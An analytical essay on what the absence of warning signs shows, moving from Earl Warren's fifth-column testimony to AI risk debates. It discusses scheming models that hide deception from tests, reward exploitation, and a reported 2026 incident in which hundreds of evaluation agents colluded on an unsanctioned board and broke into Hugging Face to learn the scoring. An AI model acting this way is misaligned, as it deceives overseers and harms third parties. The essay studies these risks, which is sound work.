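Some defenders suggest that Warren started out almost certain. If his credence in a fifth column was 95 percent, and the absence of sabotage was nine-tenths as probable with a fifth column as without one, his credence should have fallen to about 94.5 percent. He could have reasoned correctly and remained about as frightened as before. One reader proposed that officials had secret grounds for such a belief, including informants and the decoded Japanese messages known as MAGIC. A reply in the same discussion said that Warren certainly did not know about the decoded messages, and that the lack of sabotage was evidence against a fifth column whatever else he knew. The claim about sabotage is correct on the two-hypothesis comparison. Good evidence from elsewhere can justify staying worried despite the lack of sabotage, but it doesn't make that lack a further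 reason for worry.

Warren may not have made this mistake. On the narrower reading, in which he took a fifth column for granted and inferred only that it was waiting, his inference is sound. In the table, if saboteurs of some kind exist, the chance that they are a disciplined group rises from 40 percent before the quiet winter to 75 percent after it. The commenter who defended this reading at greatest length concluded that Warren probably went wrong before the passage Yudkowsky quotes, in whatever made him so sure that there was a fifth column.

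This reading is mostly persuasive but slightly too favorable to Warren, who gave no weight to the view that the quiet was reassuring. In the extract published as *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, he says that "the only reason" California had not had a disaster was that it had been "timed for a different date". That excludes the possibility that nobody was planning one, which is the hypothesis that quiet supports best. A person can reasonably think innocence improbable, but should still consider it when explaining why nothing has happened.

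The argument over the example continued on 13 July 2025, when a critic posted "against that one rationalist mashal about japanese fifth-columnists" on LessWrong (*mashal* is Hebrew for parable). The testimony is indeed a shaky parable about the theorem, because Warren never had to say how he would have interpreted sabotage, and several consistent sets of beliefs fit what he did say. It is a better example of Yudkowsky's first complaint, which was about explaining an observation without asking whether a rival hypothesis explains it better.

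The best defence of Warren's reasoning does little to justify the policy he was recommending. As one commenter pointed out, removing a whole population would need very strong evidence that support for a fifth column was widespread, not just that a fifth column existed. A disciplined ring could have been small. Scattered sabotage by people whom no organisation controlled was most likely if disaffection was widespread, so the quiet winter counted most heavily against widespread disaffection. In the table, the probability of uncoordinated saboteurs falls from 30 percent to 8.

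## What does the absence of warning signs show about AI risk?

Some researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people will one day pursue their own aims and that nobody will be able to stop them. For several years after chatbots came into wide use, AI systems mostly did what people asked. This behavior should have reassured people only to the extent that it was more likely if the fears were wrong than if they were right.

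### Did the theories predict trouble?

In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a critic complained that people who fear an AI catastrophe rarely bet on it or make numerical predictions. A pessimist compared AI with FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that seemed healthy until it collapsed in 2022. "I expect AI to look pretty great until it explodes," the pessimist wrote. The critic called this a weakness, because a rival theory that gives a higher probability to what happens in the meantime should become more credible relative to the pessimist's. The pessimist accepted this rule but thought that both theories made the same predictions for the near future. Few pessimists had expected everyone to be dead by 2023, so survival until then was hardly evidence against them, though survival for another 20 or 30 years would be.

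This position is consistent, since calm that is equally likely under both theories has a likelihood ratio of 1. Pessimists also did not invent it to explain the calm away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described an AI that behaves better under testing as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to turn against its makers.

The critic's argument was stronger when applied to separate parts of the theory. Pessimists had long argued that it is very hard to specify human goals so that a machine does what people want. The critic took this to imply that people would struggle to get useful help from GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. If GPT-4 had kept misunderstanding its users, people would have treated that as evidence for the theory, so its helpfulness must be evidence against it.

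Another participant objected that the theory was about machines far more capable than GPT-4, and that a good theory of Go should not lose credence because it works badly for chess. That is a fair defence of a theory that implied nothing about GPT-4, but some people did have expectations about how such a model would behave. One participant had found it plausible in 2019 that behaviour as good as GPT-4's would require elaborate new methods. A simple method was enough, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more common. Someone else said that things had gone "basically exactly as I expected", and that the method would fail later, in systems that act more independently and understand their own situation better. GPT-4's good behaviour should have changed the views of the participant it surprised much more than the views of the one who expected it.

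The same success could also be bad news about how carefully companies will try to control AI, which is a separate question from how hard AI is to control. One participant worried that a simple method that works for now gives companies no reason to develop methods that would keep working on more capable systems.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room, and people sitting beside others who ignored it mostly stayed in their seats. A fire alarm gets people moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no comparable signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. His claim is about what would make people agree to act, and it doesn't imply that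 there will be no evidence. An alarm that stays silent whether or not there is a fire provides no evidence either way, but a lack of smoke is still some evidence that there is no fire.

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to a blogger's review of the book. A commenter on his post wrote that it would be fair to criticise an argument for doom if it had predicted that AIs the size of Claude, Anthropic's model, would be "obviously sociopathic". But if a theory never implied that proof would be available by now, the commenter argued, the lack of proof is no reason to disbelieve it, and a doubter should instead say "my prior is low".

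Another reader replied to the commenter that if the leading experts write a whole book without convincing evidence, its absence counts against their thesis. This is right in principle, as it was for Vibram's missing study. But the absence is only weak evidence against the thesis if, as the commenter thought, convincing evidence probably wouldn't exist yet even if the thesis were true.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. Being unfalsifiable protects a theory less than it seems to, because if no observation before the catastrophe could lower our credence in it, none could raise it either, and our credence stays at its prior. The participant who made the comparison with Go accepted this, and said that people who reject the worry should attack the arguments for it rather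 than point to the behaviour of present systems.

### A clean test for deception

The absence of warning signs is harder to interpret if an AI may be *scheming*, which means hiding aims its makers would reject so that it can pursue them later. A skilled schemer would look much the same as a harmless system.

A 2022 LessWrong post describes a hypothetical company that measures the abilities a model would need for deception, in models of increasing size. The scores rise at first and then fall in the largest models. Either the largest models really are worse at deceiving, or they are good enough at it to hide the ability. The post recommends suspicion because abilities seldom get worse as models grow.

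A commenter objected to the statement that seeing the precursors of deception, but "suspiciously" not deception itself, is evidence for deception. Seeing deception would also be evidence for it, and seeing it and not seeing it can't both make deception more likely. Another commenter replied with an example in which an AI is equally likely to be honest, to try to deceive and get caught, or to deceive too well for the test to catch. If the test finds no deception, it rules out the second possibility and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. The probability of undetectable deception rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the probability of any deception falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The second commenter noted that Yudkowsky's internment case has the same structure.

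The clean test doesn't help distinguish the honest AI from the undetectable one, since they remain as likely as each other. But the rise in the undetectable AI's probability to 1/2 still matters in practice. A company can withhold or retrain an AI that it catches deceiving, so it most needs to worry about the undetectable one.

A series of models can provide better evidence than one. The post argued that if the scores never rise as models grow, that is good evidence against hidden deception, because a model between those too weak to deceive and those able to hide it should try to deceive and fail to hide it. The inference is weaker if the ability to hide deception arrives suddenly, or if the models tested are too far apart in size to include the one that would fail.

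### What the visible reasoning did not contain

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers another place to look for warning signs. In November 2025, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argued for partial reassurance. Its main example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 knows a great deal about how companies train AI, can reason at length about consequences, and sometimes exploits flaws in the way training scores its answers. In 2022, the essayist would have given such a model some real chance of scheming. Yet R1's visible reasoning in ordinary training showed no trace of scheming, even in a version that DeepSeek had not trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

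The author then asked why. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on scheming in 2023, had suggested that plotting might use up computation a model needs for its task, so training would select against it. The author doubted that this explains R1, which has plenty of room to think. A more likely explanation is that models learn their habits of reasoning mostly from human writing, in which people working hard on a math problem are rarely plotting something else, and that later training changes those habits only slightly. The author estimated a chance of about 15 percent that the first AIs able to speed up safety research tenfold would be scheming, down from the roughly 25 percent they might have guessed in 2022. They still called 15 percent high and supported a ban on developing superintelligence.

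A single missing sign can lower a credence from 25 to 15 percent only if the sign had at least about a 12 percent chance of appearing. Call that chance e. The credence falls furthest if the sign would have proved scheming, in which case it falls to (0.25 − e)/(1 − e), which equals 0.15 when e is about 0.12. Someone who had thought scheming in a model like R1 much less likely than 12 percent could not justify so large a fall by its absence alone. The author could attribute the whole fall to that absence if they had thought scheming likely enough, or could attribute part of it to the explanations, which are new arguments about how training works.

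One reply came from a researcher who had studied an OpenAI model that reasoned openly and at great length about how to get reward. The essay's author answered that this had happened in settings that pushed the model towards misconduct, and restricted the claim to ordinary training. The author had not heard of scheming there and counted that as evidence against it, while admitting that perhaps nobody had looked closely. The researcher replied that the study made no claims about OpenAI's ordinary training in general, so hearing nothing about it was not a negative result. The researcher was right. People examined R1's visible reasoning and found no sign of scheming, which is evidence of absence, but silence about OpenAI's unpublished training records may only mean that nobody looked.

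The researcher also argued that the written reasoning of several families of models was becoming harder to read. If so, finding no scheme in it is weaker evidence that there is none. The researcher explained R1's good behaviour differently from the author, arguing that companies had not yet trained models on tasks long enough to give them hidden long-term goals. If that is right, R1's record is weak evidence about later models that do get such training. The author's explanation is more reassuring about those models, as long as they still reason in roughly human ways.

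### A forecast of one's own surprise

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches scheming, asked how much he should expect to learn before AI became dangerous. In *How will we update about scheming?* he estimated about a 25 percent chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be schemers, and considered what might change that estimate. Such a forecast makes it harder to decide afterwards that one had expected whatever happened.

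Looking back in 2026, Greenblatt thought he would have given models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that year, about a 2 percent chance of scheming. In an unpublished draft from October 2024, he had given considerably more capable models about a 4 percent chance. If the chance of seeing a sign is 2 percent, not seeing it can lower a credence of 25 percent only to about 23.5 percent. Greenblatt therefore had little reason to be reassured if models as capable as Mythos Preview didn't scheme.

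He did become less worried about scheming in the period before AI fully automates AI research, but mostly for another reason. He had feared that companies would build models that reason at length in an internal form nobody can read. AI had since come a good part of the way to automating research without that change, so he thought it less likely to come in time to matter. This too is an inference from something that didn't happen, but something he had considered fairly likely. He had also come to expect AI companies to handle the risk less competently, so his optimism about the outcome did not rise as much as his estimate of the technical difficulty fell.

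### Safe so far

A familiar complaint about AI safety is that people worried about systems that took 10^24 calculations to train, found them safe, and moved on to worrying about systems that took 10^25. A hypothetical example shows that the complaint is partly right. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI never becomes dangerous, and a 5 percent chance that danger starts at each of ten successive levels of capability. Also suppose that danger would be obvious as soon as it started.

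| Levels passed safely | Chance that AI is ever dangerous | Chance that danger starts at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Five safe levels eliminate 25 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the remaining 75, 50 are assigned to "never dangerous" and 25 to the five levels still to come, so the probability that AI ever becomes dangerous is now 25/75, or 33 percent. The probability that it becomes dangerous at the next level is 5/75, or 6.7 percent. People who worried at the start should now be less worried about AI as a whole but slightly more worried about the next level.

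These numbers depend on how the probability of danger was first spread across the levels. Someone who had put all 50 points on the last three levels would still be at 50 percent after five safe ones, much like the pessimist of 2023. The numbers also depend on whether danger would be visible. If a dangerous AI had an even chance of passing unnoticed, five apparently safe levels would lower the total probability of danger only to 43 percent, and about a third of that would be the chance that the danger had already begun.

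### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

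If the incident is evidence that AI is heading for catastrophe, its earlier absence was evidence against that, though not necessarily equally strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an incident has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. For someone who starts out thinking catastrophe is 30 percent likely, an incident should raise that probability to 68 percent, while a quiet year should lower it only to 28 percent. It can therefore be reasonable to find an incident very alarming even if the quiet year before it was only slightly reassuring. Four quiet years, if independent, have a larger effect and lower the probability to 23 percent. An incident in the fifth year then raises it to 60 percent, rather than the 68 percent someone would reach by ignoring the quiet years.

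If calm was equally likely whether or not AI was heading for catastrophe, as pessimists argued in 2023, then trouble of this kind was also equally likely in both cases, and the break-in is no evidence either way. Optimists who cited years of good behaviour as evidence of safety cannot now dismiss the incident as irrelevant.

The break-in shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in breaking rules their makers meant them to follow, but it is much weaker evidence of scheming. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, which concerns the immediate task rather than a long-term aim. It would be a far more direct sign of scheming if an AI hid the same long-term aim across many unrelated tasks, but METR's findings about the break-in do not establish that.

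Catching an agent misbehaving is evidence that this particular agent is not an undetectable deceiver, as in the example of the three AIs. But those AIs were alternatives, whereas companies build one model after another, and the next may have the same faults and more skill. Catching a clumsy system can therefore raise the probability that a later one will misbehave without getting caught.

The absence of warning signs is evidence of low AI risk only to the extent that someone would have noticed the signs if the risk were high. In October 2026 METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than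 because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The lack of alarming findings was therefore weak evidence about the models' aims. METR's agreement depended instead on the models' limited capabilities, which are a good reason to think the risk was low in July 2026 but give little reason to expect it to stay low as models improve.

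Carlsmith applied the same rule to warning signs that have not yet come. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who expect to be much more frightened once they see advanced AI up close should be more frightened already. If someone puts the risk at 5 percent but thinks there is an even chance that they will later put it at 20 percent, their current estimate is too low, because the average of 20 percent and zero is already 10 percent. The same applies to expected reassurance, so someone at 30 percent who is sure that next year's tests will bring them down to 20 should be at 20 now. Someone who had been nearly certain that an incident like the break-in would happen by 2026 had little reason to become more worried when it did.
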